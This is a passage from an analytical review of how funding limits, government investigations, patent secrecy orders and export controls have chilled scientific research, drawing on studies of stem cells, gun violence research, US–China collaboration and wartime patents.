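American research on adult and animal stem cells, which was not restricted, seems to have slipped along with research on human embryonic stem cells. This hints that scientists did not simply move from one to the other. If they had, American work on adult and animal cells would have grown, and human embryonic research would have compared even less favorably with it than with RNAi. The table shows that it compared more favorably. The controversy may have frightened people away from the whole subject, or laboratories that used several kinds of stem cell together may have lost momentum on all of them. The international figures give little support to a wider scare, since the ten restrictive countries had 28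 percent of the world's papers on other stem cells after 1999, about the same as their share since 1980.

### From moral objections to fear of misuse

The limits on stem cell research rested on moral objections to destroying embryos, not on fear that the published results would help someone do harm. This affects how far the findings apply to dangerous research.

Furman and colleagues expected scientists to work around a funding limit most successfully when the field was exciting, other money was available and most scientists disagreed with the reasons for the limit. Stem cell research met all three conditions, but they apply less well to experiments that make viruses more transmissible, which some virologists consider too risky and which a university might not want to advertise to donors. Like the stem cell policy, the pauses in gain-of-function funding withheld only federal money, so well-connected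 laboratories would probably have coped better with them too. But private funding does not exempt a laboratory from a criminal law or the select agent rules.

Displacement also has different consequences when the concern is safety. When Harvard raised money from donors, federal taxpayers did not pay for research that many of them opposed, so the policy achieved part of its purpose. A rule against risky virus research is meant to prevent a pandemic, which can start in a privately funded laboratory or in another country. If scientists respond to such a rule by finding foreign partners, the total risk may not fall, and it could rise if the partners have weaker safety standards. Vakili and colleagues describe the movement of stem cell research as scientific resilience, but the same movement in dangerous research would mean that the rule had failed.

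### Gun research after the Dickey Amendment

Public health researchers began studying guns as a cause of injury in the 1970s and 1980s, with support from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Some linked gun ownership to a higher risk of death, and gun rights groups objected. In 1996 Congress barred the CDC from using its injury prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control." This provision is known as the Dickey Amendment, a name also used for the ban on funding embryo research.

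Taken literally, the amendment forbade only advocacy, not research on gun violence, so any research that stopped because of its wording stopped because of a chilling effect. Even so, Betz, Ranney and Wintemute (2016), in *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research*, describe it as a prohibition on CDC funding for research on firearm injuries. Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues (2013), in *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional Action*, report that the amendment left CDC officials and researchers unsure what they could study and led to significant declines in funding. Because the uncertainty and the loss of funding came together, it is hard to say what effect either would have had alone.

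Kellermann and Rivara (2013) write in *Silencing the Science on Gun Research* that nobody knew precisely what the clause allowed, and that no federal employee was willing to risk a career or the agency's funding to find out. CDC support for outside gun research soon dried up. Congress later extended similar language to the NIH, after the NIH funded a 2009 study of whether carrying a gun affects a person's risk of being shot.

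### Predicting research from deaths

The best-known estimate of the damage comes from Stark and Shah (2017), in *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence and Other Leading Causes of Death*. They took the 30 leading causes of death in the United States and asked how much research each would receive if research followed deaths. In simplified form, they fitted the line

log(papers) = a + b × log(death rate)

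where a and b are the values that best fit all 30 causes, and they did the same for federal funding. The gap between a cause's position and the line shows how neglected or favored it is for the number of people it kills.

| Gun violence, 2004–2015 | Predicted from deaths | Observed | Observed as a share of predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal funding | $1.4 billion | $22 million | 1.6% |
| Publications | 38,897 | 1,738 | 4.5% |

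Stark and Shah found fewer papers on guns, relative to the death rate, than on any other cause of death they compared. Road accidents, which killed slightly more people than guns, had 44,710 papers, a little more than their death rate predicted. Critics of the paper's comparison between guns and sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, objected that death certificates record sepsis unreliably. The certificates recorded about 391,000 sepsis deaths over eleven years, while a later CDC study estimated 168,000 to 381,000 in a single year. Stark told The Trace (2017), a news outlet that covers gun violence, that if he rewrote the paper, he might emphasize road accidents instead.

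The gap is too large for any plausible correction to the death counts to close, but it does not show that the Dickey Amendment was the cause. Stark and Shah compared causes of death over a single period that began eight years after the amendment. If gun research was already this scarce in 1995, the amendment changed little. Falls received even less funding relative to their death rate than guns did, although Congress had never warned anyone against studying them. Stark and Shah also point out that injuries in general receive little research money.

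Ladapo and colleagues came closer to answering the question by comparing, over time, the number of papers on firearms and young people with the number on other leading causes of death among the young. Firearm papers increased between 1991 and 2010, but by less than the researchers expected.

Other counts seem to conflict. In the interview *Research Into Gun Violence Plunged Over 15 Year Period*, a researcher who counted fifty years of publications reports that gun violence's share of all scientific research fell by 64 percent in the fifteen years after the mid-1990s. The economist John Lott (2019), a prominent critic of gun control, told a House committee that the number of firearm papers in medical journals had not fallen after 1996, and that advocates had mistaken a falling share for a falling number.

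Lott is right about the difference, but a steady number of papers does not rule out a chill, since the field might otherwise have grown. The share of all research is also an imperfect measure, because science as a whole may have grown for reasons unrelated to guns. Gun homicides also fell steeply after 1993, which could have reduced interest in the subject regardless of what Congress did. Ladapo and colleagues' comparison with other causes of death among the young is more convincing than either measure, although it covers only part of the field.

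### Can fear be separated from lack of money?

Looking at researchers who did not depend on the CDC could help separate them. If the amendment worked only through money, their output should not have fallen. If it did fall, that would suggest that something beyond the loss of one agency's grants was involved, although a general loss of interest in the subject would produce the same decline.

The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, kept funding gun studies after 1996 (*Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research*, 2026). Its grants favored criminal investigation and deterrence over the social and environmental causes that public health researchers study. So some of the apparent loss of gun research was a shift in topic, with less work on preventing shootings and relatively more on policing them.

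The Trace (2022) also reports that researchers kept words such as "firearms" out of proposals and even manuscripts. One said that using them might endanger "the research funding for an entire unit at a university." A shortage of money would not explain this behavior, since a scientist who merely lacked a grant would have no reason to disguise a finished paper. Avoiding these words also makes publication counts less reliable, because a search for the usual terms could miss those papers.

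Fear may have caused the lack of money for firearms research. If Kellermann and Rivara are right, CDC officials were afraid of Congress and stopped making grants that the law still allowed, which left university researchers short of funds. Comparing publication counts cannot separate the effects of fear and lack of money in a case like this, though the CDC's internal records of proposals might.

The return of federal money does not settle the question either. In 2019 Congress approved $25 million a year for gun violence research, split equally between the CDC and the NIH. It kept the Dickey Amendment but clarified that the amendment does not prohibit such research. Between 2017–2019 and 2020–2022, registered clinical trials on gun violence rose by 90 percent and publications by 86 percent, according to HealthDay's *U.S. research into gun violence is growing, thanks to new federal funding*.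 Megan Ranney of Yale, who helped produce those figures, called federal funding "a motivator and legitimator", which implies that the grants reassured researchers as well as paying them. She has long campaigned for this funding, so she is not neutral.

Some of the growth had other causes. Publications had started to recover in 2013 and 2014, after the Sandy Hook school shooting and years before Congress approved the new money. The NIH also first used the word "firearm" in a call for proposals in 2013, while the restrictions were still in force, according to *Shirtsleeves to shirtsleeves in three research generations*. In the count that HealthDay reported, 47 percent of the papers had no funding. Evidently, many researchers could write about guns without a grant, so a lack of grants cannot fully explain why they had written so little before.

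The new money has not reached every subject. In 2018 a panel of leading researchers asked for more work on where guns used in crimes come from and how they pass from legal shops to the black market. The Trace (2024) found that in the previous five years the CDC and the NIH had funded 16 grants on safe gun storage but no studies of the illegal supply. Research on supply leads more directly to questions about regulating gun sales, so officials or applicants may still be avoiding it. They may also think it is the Justice Department's responsibility. The grant lists do not include rejected proposals or ideas that researchers never submitted.

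## Natural experiments with investigations: US scientists who worked with China

Gun researchers lost their grants just as officials became afraid of Congress, so it is hard to tell which caused the damage. A cleaner test became possible in 2018, when the US government began investigating scientists it suspected of concealing income or jobs in China. The government did not outlaw research with Chinese colleagues, and scientists could continue it, even on US government grants, if they reported their foreign ties correctly. The end of a partnership that depended on concealment would be a direct effect of the investigations, but if scientists with nothing to hide also ended theirs, that would be evidence of a chilling effect.

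### What the government alleged

On August 20, 2018, Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, sent American universities an open letter calling for investigations into foreign influence and undisclosed foreign funding. The agency asked universities about hundreds of scientists, mostly about foreign support they had not declared on their grants. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) reports that by July 2021 the known cases involved 214 scientists from at least 93 institutions. The inquiry officially covered all countries, but 90 percent of these cases concerned resources from China or activities there. Some scientists had their grants suspended or lost their jobs, and a few faced criminal investigation.

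In November 2018 the Justice Department announced the China Initiative, which it said would counter Chinese economic espionage. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 77 cases. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) notes that only a small share included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Many of the cases were against researchers who had taken federal money without reporting all their Chinese posts and income. The department ended the program in early 2022, after critics accused it of racial profiling.

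### Fewer citations for American scientists

Jia and colleagues identified 35,140 life scientists in the United States who led research and had published with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014. They compared this group with 78,086 scientists who had co-authors in other foreign countries in those years but none in China up to 2018. Relative to the second group, the scientists with Chinese co-authors published about 2.1 percent fewer papers in medicine and the life sciences from 2019 to 2021, and citations to those papers were 10.1 percent lower. *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*, a summary of an earlier version of the study by Stanford SCCEI, a research center on China's economy, gives declines of 1.9 and 7.1 percent, so the citation figure depends a good deal on the details of the analysis.

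The unadjusted averages, which cover papers in all subjects, show why:

| Citations to the papers a scientist published in a year | 2015–2018 | 2019–2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists with Chinese co-authors | 383.8 | 147.4 | −62% |
| Scientists with other foreign co-authors | 114.0 | 47.9 | −58% |

Both groups' figures fell steeply because recent papers had had little time to collect citations. The first group's average fell to 38.4 percent of its earlier level and the second's to 42.0 percent. The ratio of the two is 0.91, a relative loss of about 9 percent for the first group. Adjusting for each scientist's earlier output and ethnicity raises the loss to 10.5 percent. This estimate is a small gap between two very large declines, and it would be wrong if the two groups' papers collect citations at different speeds. Jia and colleagues also counted "hit" papers, which do well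 compared with others in their subfield, and found a similar loss.

The comparison group may exaggerate the effect. Jia and colleagues excluded anyone who had published with a Chinese co-author between 2015 and 2018, and scientists who published a lot in those years were the most likely to have done so. The remaining scientists may have been publishing less than usual, in which case their output would have recovered after 2018 whatever the government did. The group with Chinese co-authors was not selected this way. Jia and colleagues found that the two groups followed similar trends before 2019, but that check would not reveal the problem, because the exclusion applied throughout those years.

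Asian scientists lost about as many citations overall as their colleagues, but they lost roughly 7 percent more on papers with NIH funding and 20 percent more on papers with Chinese funding. Losses were also larger in fields that depended more on the NIH or had more collaboration with China. A field whose share of US–China papers was 4 percentage points higher typically had a citation loss about 6 points larger.

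Most of the decline must have come from scientists the NIH had not accused of anything, although this does not establish that they were afraid. The known cases involved 214 scientists, a number equal to 0.6 percent of the group with Chinese co-authors. If all 214 had belonged to that group, had been about as productive as the rest and had stopped publishing, the group's output would have fallen by less than 1 percent. The decline was also no greater at universities with publicly reported investigations than at others.

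### Twelve scientists explain

Jia and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists at five institutions to learn what had caused the decline. Two had lost their NIH funding for several years, and one of them had all but closed the laboratory. Others had not been under investigation but felt they had to choose between federal grants and their Chinese partners. They knew they could legally have both, but they feared any mistake in their reporting would bring intense scrutiny. They also had to consult their universities often because the rules on collaboration kept changing. In terms of Schauer's theory, both the risk of a mistaken penalty and the effort of complying had increased.

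Most of the scientists interviewed were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions. Several had relied on equipment in China or recruited students through their partners there. Several had moved to new research topics. Two thought they had done their best work with Chinese colleagues. Scientists of Chinese heritage, about half of those interviewed, felt the pressure more strongly, and the few who reported little effect were all of other backgrounds.

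With only 12 people, nearly all of them senior, the interviews cannot show how common such reactions were.

### The losses in China

Aghion and colleagues studied the Chinese side of these partnerships, comparing 23,662 researchers who had relied heavily on American co-authors and had no European ones with 17,858 who had relied on European co-authors and had no American ones. After 2018, the researchers with American partners received 6 percent fewer citations a year and published about 9 percent fewer papers in the top 5 percent of journals. Their total number of papers fell only slightly.

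The researchers found new co-authors as often as before, but the replacements had weaker citation records. The most-cited third of the researchers lost the most, about 13 percent of their citations. Losses were also large for researchers whose American co-authors had usually been listed last, the senior scientist's position in many fields, but almost zero for those whose American co-authors had mostly played supporting roles.

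The result for top journals is more reliable than the result for citations. In a statistical test, Aghion and colleagues found that the two groups' citations were not moving in parallel before 2018, but they found no such problem with top-journal papers.

Li and Wang (2024), in *Influence of political tensions on scientific productivity, citation impact, and knowledge combinations*, also found that Chinese scientists with American partners published less and received fewer citations. Their papers became less novel and less interdisciplinary, and they wrote more papers with domestic or other foreign partners. Aghion and colleagues report that these estimated losses are considerably smaller than their own, and attribute the difference to Li and Wang's matching of scientists on their output just before the policy.

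Suppose that scientists with American partners publish one paper every year, while other scientists publish one in only half of all years. To make the groups similar, a researcher might compare the first group with only those other scientists who happened to publish every year before 2018. Afterwards, this comparison group would return to an average of half a paper a year. The scientists with American partners would then seem to have gained half a paper a year relative to the comparison group, although their own output had not changed. This bias would hide part of a real loss. The criticism is sound in principle, but it comes from a paper with a competing estimate, and the example does not show how much of the difference between the estimates the bias explains.

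Aghion and colleagues describe the effect on China's total research output as relatively modest. The 23,662 researchers in their sample lost the equivalent of about 1 percent of the country's top-journal papers. To estimate the loss for all Chinese researchers, Aghion and colleagues multiplied the fall in collaboration with Americans by the sample's ratio of total losses to lost collaboration. This gives a loss of about 4 percent of all Chinese papers and 20 percent of those in top journals. A 20 percent loss is not modest, but the estimate is probably too high, because the ratio comes from researchers who were unusually dependent on Americans. Chinese output kept growing throughout.

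The share of joint papers can fall even if no one withdraws. According to *The Securitization of Science* (2026), papers with foreign co-authors fell from about 23 percent of China's output in 2018 to 18 percent in 2025, even though their number rose from roughly 140,000 to 230,000, because purely domestic research grew faster. But domestic growth cannot explain why the American contribution fell relative to the European one. Aghion and colleagues found that between 2017 and 2021 the American contribution to Chinese papers fell from 3.5 to 2.4 percent, while the European contribution stayed at 2.4 percent.

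### The pandemic and other explanations

Two of the three years that Jia and colleagues studied after the investigations began were pandemic years. Covid-19 disrupted science everywhere, but China's restrictions may have especially affected scientists with partners there. Jia and colleagues found that the decline had begun in 2019, and that leaving out papers about Covid did not change the result. The pandemic therefore probably did not cause the whole decline, though it could have made the three-year average decline larger.

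Flynn and colleagues used data that ended in 2019, so the pandemic could not have affected their results. They compared scientists in the United States who had Chinese names with other scientists there. After 2016, the productivity of those with Chinese names fell by 8 to 11 percent relative to the others, and they were 10 percent more likely to stop publishing. However, many of the scientists with Chinese names had never worked with anyone in China.

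The decline also came suspiciously fast, since many papers published in 2019 must have come from projects that were under way before Collins wrote his letter. Aghion and colleagues reply that the crackdown could have interrupted work that was almost finished. The typical researcher in their sample published every year, and journals outside the social sciences took about 22 weeks on average to review a paper, which could account for a quick fall. Papers missing because scientists never started the projects would affect the counts only later, so Jia and colleagues suspect that the eventual loss will be larger than their estimate.

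The decline may also have started before the investigations. Using researchers' online résumés, Flynn and colleagues found changes beginning around 2016, when Donald Trump was campaigning for president and describing China as an enemy. Ethnically Chinese students became 15 percent less likely to enroll in American doctoral programs, and many chose other English-speaking countries. By a rough calculation, the United States lost 5,760 Chinese doctoral students between 2016 and 2019. Ethnically Chinese graduates of American universities also became 4 percent less likely to take their first job in the United States.

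Enrollment fell more at universities in Republican-leaning states, and some of the changes extended to ethnically Chinese people from other countries. Flynn and colleagues conclude that perceived hostility deterred people, and they call this a chilling effect. This is a broader use of the term, because the hostility came partly from speeches and public opinion. Ending the investigations would not have brought back scientists deterred by that part of the hostility.

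### Do citations measure quality?

Jia and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the affected scientists did weaker work or whether other scientists became reluctant to cite it. Flynn and colleagues found that after 2016, scientists in China cited American research less, especially recent and important work, while American scientists cited Chinese research about as often as before. This makes the second explanation plausible, because Americans with Chinese co-authors probably had more readers in China than their colleagues did, and so had more citations to lose even if their papers were as good as ever.

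The evidence that quality fell is stronger in China. Researchers there who had relied on American collaborators were also cited less by other Chinese scientists, and they published less in top journals, many of which are European. American hostility would not directly explain either decline. Their new co-authors had weaker records, which is consistent with the work itself getting worse.

### Lost grants or fear?

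Lost funding certainly contributed to the drop in these scientists' output. If NIH cuts explained the whole drop, it would need no psychological explanation. In *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared 6,926 American scientists who had published at least three papers with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign partners were in other countries. From 2019, the scientists with Chinese partners received 17.5 percent less federal funding a year than the others.

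They also changed topics more. Li and colleagues measured this by comparing the journals cited in a scientist's new papers with those cited in earlier ones. The journals differed more for these scientists even before they had received any new grant, so new funders' priorities cannot explain all of the shift. But scientists who lose a Chinese partner may cite different journals because the partner's part of the work has ended, so the measure does not show that they changed topics to avoid trouble.

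Changing topic seemed to protect scientists' federal funding. Those who moved furthest from their old topics had no significant shortfall compared with similar scientists, while those who stayed lost more. This protection did not extend to scientists early in their careers, or to Asian scientists and those in sensitive fields such as nanotechnology, who probably faced the most suspicion. Research that moved to new topics was also cited less.

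Li and colleagues could not see who had applied for grants, so they could not tell whether reviewers turned down people with Chinese connections or those people stopped applying, as some scientists say in surveys. If fear kept them from applying, the chill caused the shortage of money, as it may have done in gun research. Jia and colleagues also found that citations fell for papers without NIH funding, though by less than for papers with it. Losing NIH grants could still have contributed to that decline, since a laboratory that loses its main grant may have to drop its other projects too. Fear and lost money probably both reduced output, but the data do not show how much each contributed.

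### The security case

The government had reasons to act. Flynn and colleagues note that many American measures responded to Chinese corporate espionage and to pressure on foreign companies in China to hand over technology. A funding agency also needs to know whether a scientist has a second employer so it can check for conflicts of interest and for work that someone else has already funded. In July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had still not kept pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

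People who take this threat seriously may welcome some loss of lawful collaboration in sensitive fields, and Chinese researchers in materials science and energy were among those whose output fell most. Aghion and colleagues estimate that the share of research exposed to the crackdown was about 50 percent larger in China than in America. They think the policy "produced no winners", but a government that cares most about its lead over China could see China's larger loss as a success.

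This argument is weaker for the life sciences, where Jia and colleagues found losses well beyond security-related subjects. *Network Evolution and National Interests* (2026) distinguishes the "genuine and narrow problem" of protecting military and dual-use research from the broader American response to China's rise in science. Cutting ties may also hold China back less over time. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) finds that Chinese inventors increasingly build on Chinese science, and warns against a policy that assumes "leverage it no longer holds." None of these researchers measured how much espionage or theft the investigations prevented, so their work can't show whether the security benefits outweighed the losses.

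### After the China Initiative

The NIH continued its own inquiries after the Justice Department closed the China Initiative. *Pandora's Box* (2024) reports that in August 2024 Monica Bertagnolli, then the agency's director, acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers. She maintained that the NIH had not discriminated. Some universities said they had felt pressure to act against scientists on weak evidence of deliberate wrongdoing because they feared losing NIH money, which fits the model of institutional caution described earlier.

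Scientific partnerships that broke up around 2018 and 2019 have only partly recovered, according to *Network Evolution and National Interests*. Scrutiny has meanwhile increased again. Seth (2026), in *‘China Initiative 2.0’*, reports that Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor now in private practice, told a panel in June 2026 that he was seeing a "large uptick" in federal and state investigations of researchers with links to China. Samson (2026), in *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*, reports that immigration lawyers and civil rights advocates believe the administration has rebuilt the China Initiative without its name. These are lawyers' and campaigners' impressions, and neither article counts cases. A US ban on funding certain research in "countries of concern", adopted in 2026, will make any new chilling effect harder to measure, because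 some joint work that was lawful in 2018 can no longer receive federal money.

Fisher said that most of the new investigations had not led to charges. But some of his clients had been stopped at the border or had their homes searched, which may still deter their colleagues.

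## Patent secrecy and export controls

The government's investigations of scientists with Chinese partners put pressure on people whose research remained lawful, but governments can also restrict the knowledge itself. A secrecy order forbids an inventor to disclose an invention and delays its patent. An export control requires a license to transfer listed goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or persons. Economists have measured the effects of both on companies but know much less about how export controls affect universities.

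### Secrecy orders in the Second World War

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in exchange for publishing how the invention works. A secrecy order blocks both the patent and the publication while it is in force. In July 1940, Congress authorized the US Patent Office to issue such orders when publication might be "detrimental to the public safety or defense." According to *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022), examiners forwarded sensitive applications to technical staff from four agencies, and a recommendation from any one of them was enough for an order. The inventor then received a standard letter and could not appeal. From 1941, inventors who disclosed an invention under a secrecy order could face two years in prison.

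The patent office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, roughly one for every 25 applications. In cryptography and radar, the orders covered more than half of the applications filed in some years. On November 30, 1945, the office lifted almost all the orders, leaving fewer than 800 in force, mostly on nuclear energy.

Gross compared firms that had all patented before the war and received at least one secrecy order, but had different shares of their wartime applications made secret. Comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would have been misleading, because officials had picked out the more important inventions for secrecy. He then looked at whether each firm went back to patenting in the affected field.

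Many firms did not return to patenting in fields where their wartime applications had become secret. In 1946–1950, a firm whose wartime applications in a field had all become secret was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field than a firm that had lost almost none to secrecy, after adjusting for their prewar records. The gap was still about 25 points in 1956–1960. For a firm with half of its applications made secret, the estimated gap in 1946–1950 would be half as large. Firms without wartime government research contracts accounted for most of the decline.

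The estimate for small firms is much larger, at 67 points in the first five years after the war, but it is less convincing because the small firms that later lost the most to secrecy may already have been leaving these fields in the late 1930s. Gross estimates a fall of 27 points for those years, although this could be due to chance.

The wartime orders did not forbid anyone to invent in these fields after 1945, so their direct effect can't explain why firms stayed away. Firms may have feared further orders, since the Patent Office kept its wartime powers until 1952, and Congress had by then passed a peacetime version. They may also have found it too expensive to move engineers and equipment back from other work. Gross could not observe inventions that firms kept as trade secrets, so some of the decline may be in patenting rather than in research. He thinks this less likely, because large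 firms would then have reacted more strongly than small ones.

### The effect on other people's inventions

Because nearly all the orders ended together, an invention from 1940 stayed secret much longer than one from 1945. Gross used this difference to study whether secrecy discouraged later work by others. Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940, relative to ordinary patents of the same age and field. The difference came mainly from citing patents filed three or four years after the original. Gross calls this a "lost generation" of inventions.

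Gross found no such pattern among government contractors, who could ask permission to share secret inventions with suppliers, or among all secret patents taken together. Patents did not list citations until 1947, so the data omit the earliest follow-on work. As a check, he traced words that first appeared in patent titles during the war and found a similar pattern in how often later patents used them.

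Secrecy also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogs of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10 percent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a typical catalog, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in the 1944 or 1946 catalogs. By 1949 the two groups did not clearly differ.

The policy seems to have kept the patented inventions secret. Until 1945, new terms from secret patents spread no faster than other new terms, either in the text of other patents or in the books that Google has scanned, but then their use jumped. One of these terms was "radar", which first appeared in the title of a patent filed in March 1942. But the government was also classifying its own military research, so patent secrecy was not the only reason radar stayed out of the books.

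### Secrecy orders since 1951

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, secrecy orders last one year, but agencies can renew them and inventors can appeal. The orders are much rarer than in wartime. Between 2005 and 2015, the Patent Office received 5.8 million applications and issued 1,171 orders, about one for every 5,000 applications.

Economists who study these orders face the problem that nobody can cite an invention that is still secret. In *Do patents enable disclosure?*, De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024) instead looked at the older, published patents that each secret invention built on. If a secret invention had been public, it would probably have led other inventors to do more with the same older ideas.

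They found 505 older patents cited by inventions that then stayed secret for more than three years. They matched these with 1,244 older patents cited by ordinary inventions. The matched patents came from the same field and year, and had received exactly the same number of citations before the secrecy order. After that, the two groups diverged:

| Average citations received since the secrecy order | Older patents behind secret inventions | Older patents behind ordinary inventions |
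|---|---|---|
| By the time the secret invention was published | 2.33 | 3.72 |
| Five years after that | 3.67 | 6.23 |

After adjusting for other differences, de Rassenfosse and colleagues estimate a loss of 1.35 citations during the secrecy period. They describe this as about 40 percent, using the average of 3.31 for both groups combined. The loss is 36 percent of the ordinary group's average of 3.72. A statistical model designed for counts gives a loss of 29 percent. The gap kept growing in the five years after the secret inventions became public, when the older patents they built on gained 1.34 citations, compared with 2.51 for the others.

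Inventors in sensitive fields might have kept working but stopped applying for patents, which would produce the same figures. That is unlikely to fully explain the figures, because citations also fell by more than a third in fields where the government had imposed no secrecy orders. Orders lasting less than a year had no measurable effect, as expected, because patents usually took longer than that to be published anyway.

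These losses are not a chilling effect as defined here. The missing inventions were lawful, but nobody made them because the would-be inventors did not know about an idea they could have used, not because they were afraid. Citations from inventors within 500 kilometers showed no clear decline, perhaps because people nearby could learn about the work in other ways. If an invention is truly dangerous, the government may also want fewer people to imitate or improve it.

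Secrecy orders could also deter research, since inventors can't easily tell which ideas will attract one. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) reported that the government had not released its current criteria. The Federation's *Invention Secrecy Activity* shows new orders rising from 45 in fiscal year 2020 to 125 in 2023 and 356 in 2024, when a total of 6,471 were in effect. The Navy and Air Force requested most of the new orders. None of the 2024 orders were imposed on private inventors, compared with 25 in 2023.

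### How export controls reach a laboratory

Secrecy orders apply to inventors who seek patents, while export controls can apply to anyone who shares knowledge on a control list with a foreigner, including a professor talking to a student.

The US State Department controls exports of military technology, while the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of dual-use items. The Commerce rules define "technology" as information needed to develop, make or use a listed item, such as the confidential recipe for a chip. Under the bureau's *§ 734.13 Export*, giving such technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export, known as a deemed export. A conversation can be enough under *§ 734.15 Release*, and so can letting someone inspect equipment in a way that reveals how it works.

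Whether the exporter needs a license depends on the technology and the person's nationality. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, the Commerce Department looks at the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, while the State Department considers every country where the person has ever been a citizen or is now a permanent resident. An Iranian engineer who became a Canadian citizen would therefore be Canadian under the Commerce rules, but both Iranian and Canadian under the State Department's.

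Many American laboratories depend on foreign doctoral students, so without an exemption these rules would disrupt a great deal of research. The fundamental research exclusion exempts research whose results are meant to be published without restriction. It grew out of a Cold War dispute over Soviet access to American science. In 1982 a panel led by Dale Corson concluded that, for most university research, the benefits of complete openness outweighed the short-term military benefit to the Soviet Union. President Reagan adopted a similar principle in a 1985 directive, which said that fundamental research should be as unrestricted as possible and that the government should use classification when national security requires it to control federally funded results. The National Academies describe the directive as still the foundation of US policy on restricting scientific publication.

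### One student and one sponsor

A doctoral student from China might be helping an American university laboratory develop a more sensitive infrared detector that is on the Commerce Department's control list. The detector could help firefighters see through smoke or soldiers see at night.

If the laboratory intends to publish everything it discovers and has accepted no restrictions, a foreign student can take part in the research and read the results without a license. Her professor also needs no license to submit the paper to a foreign journal for review, according to the government's questions and answers for researchers in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001).

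Suppose a company offers the laboratory its confidential method for making an existing detector. If the method is controlled, the university needs a license before it can show it to the student. The exclusion covers the results of fundamental research, but not controlled technology that researchers receive in order to do it. The University of California warns that a nondisclosure agreement covering controlled information can also make a license necessary, even on a fundamental research project.

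Finally, suppose the company doesn't share its method but pays for the research and wants to see papers before publication. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) rules, the exclusion still applies if the company may only check for confidential information it supplied, or briefly delay a paper to protect a patent. If the company can veto publication, the results no longer count as fundamental research, and the student may need a license to see her own laboratory's results. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the university also loses the exclusion if a sponsor demands that only US citizens work on the project.

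Export controls exempt research because it is open, even if it concerns something useful to a foreign army, such as a detector. Controlling one student's access to a discovery achieves little if the whole world can soon read about it. This makes it awkward for scientists to hold back a dangerous detail, because a result they decide to restrict can become subject to export controls. The National Academies note that controls may apply to information removed from a scientific paper, so a scientist who cut a risky passage might then need a license to discuss it with a foreign colleague.

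### How universities respond

Some universities avoid these problems by refusing export-controlled research. In Axios' *Trump administration's proposed export controls could hinder tech research* (2018), Steve Eisner, Stanford's director of export compliance, said that Stanford, Harvard, MIT and other leading institutions "do not take export controlled work by policy." He explained that every student should be able to participate, whatever their citizenship.

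Such a policy stops research that the law allows, since a university could apply for licenses or do the work with people who do not need them. This resembles a chilling effect, but Eisner's stated motive was equal treatment of students rather than fear of punishment. The work may move to a company or a government laboratory. A count of university publications can't measure how much research universities turn away or how much of it takes place elsewhere.

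Researchers also have reason to fear export controls because individuals can go to prison for violating them. In 2008 a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, of violating the State Department's rules by giving Chinese and Iranian graduate students access to data from an Air Force drone project. The university's export control officer had warned him, and the jury had to find that he knew he was breaking the law. The United States Studies Centre's *From lecture halls to jail cells* cites his case as evidence that violations can happen without apparent malice, through routine acts such as sharing drafts, but the case is a poor example of an innocent mistake.

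Recent proposals in Congress could weaken the exclusion in practice. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) describes a bill, introduced in both houses in September 2025, that would deny federal money for fundamental research with many Chinese institutions. Congress also considered, but did not enact, a requirement that universities track some Pentagon-funded researchers after they left their jobs. Scientists could still have published under either proposal, but open research with certain partners would have become harder to fund or more burdensome. That could discourage such research even if the exclusion stayed in the regulations unchanged.

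### Effects on companies

The most detailed studies of export controls concern companies, and some of them find that restricted countries did more research as a result.

In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined a June 2007 US rule that restricted sales of dual-use products for military purposes in China. After public comments, the government cut the draft list from 77 product groups to 59. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese firms that had imported the controlled products with firms that had imported only products dropped from the draft.

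Affected firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by about 90 percent in value relative to the comparison group. Their imports of these goods from all countries fell by 55 percent. But their spending on research and development rose by 49 percent, their patent applications by 41 percent and the number of their active inventors by 30 percent. Chinese companies that had supplied similar products to the affected firms more than quadrupled their patent applications in related technologies.

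Part of the fall in trade looks like a chilling effect on American exporters. The rule required a license only if an exporter knew, or should have known, that a product was meant for military use in China. Liu and colleagues report that smaller exporters in particular had trouble tracing Chinese companies' ties to the military, and that many firms avoided any sale that might be risky. The figures do not show how many of the lost sales would have been lawful.

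The Chinese increase in research is harder to attribute to the rule. The U.S. government chose the 18 omitted products based on their military uses, how much the United States exported and whether China could buy them elsewhere. The controlled products were therefore more likely to be ones that China could not easily replace and had military reasons to develop. In 2006 China had adopted a long-term plan to build up its own technology, and if the plan favored those products, some of the growth would have happened without the rule.

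By contrast, Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found that being on the US Entity List did not raise Chinese companies' research spending, using data from 2015 to 2022. Suppliers need a license to send listed companies controlled American goods or technology. The two results can both be right, because the 2007 rule restricted products that thousands of firms could learn to replace, while the Entity List singles out particular companies, which may lose customers and partners as well as supplies.

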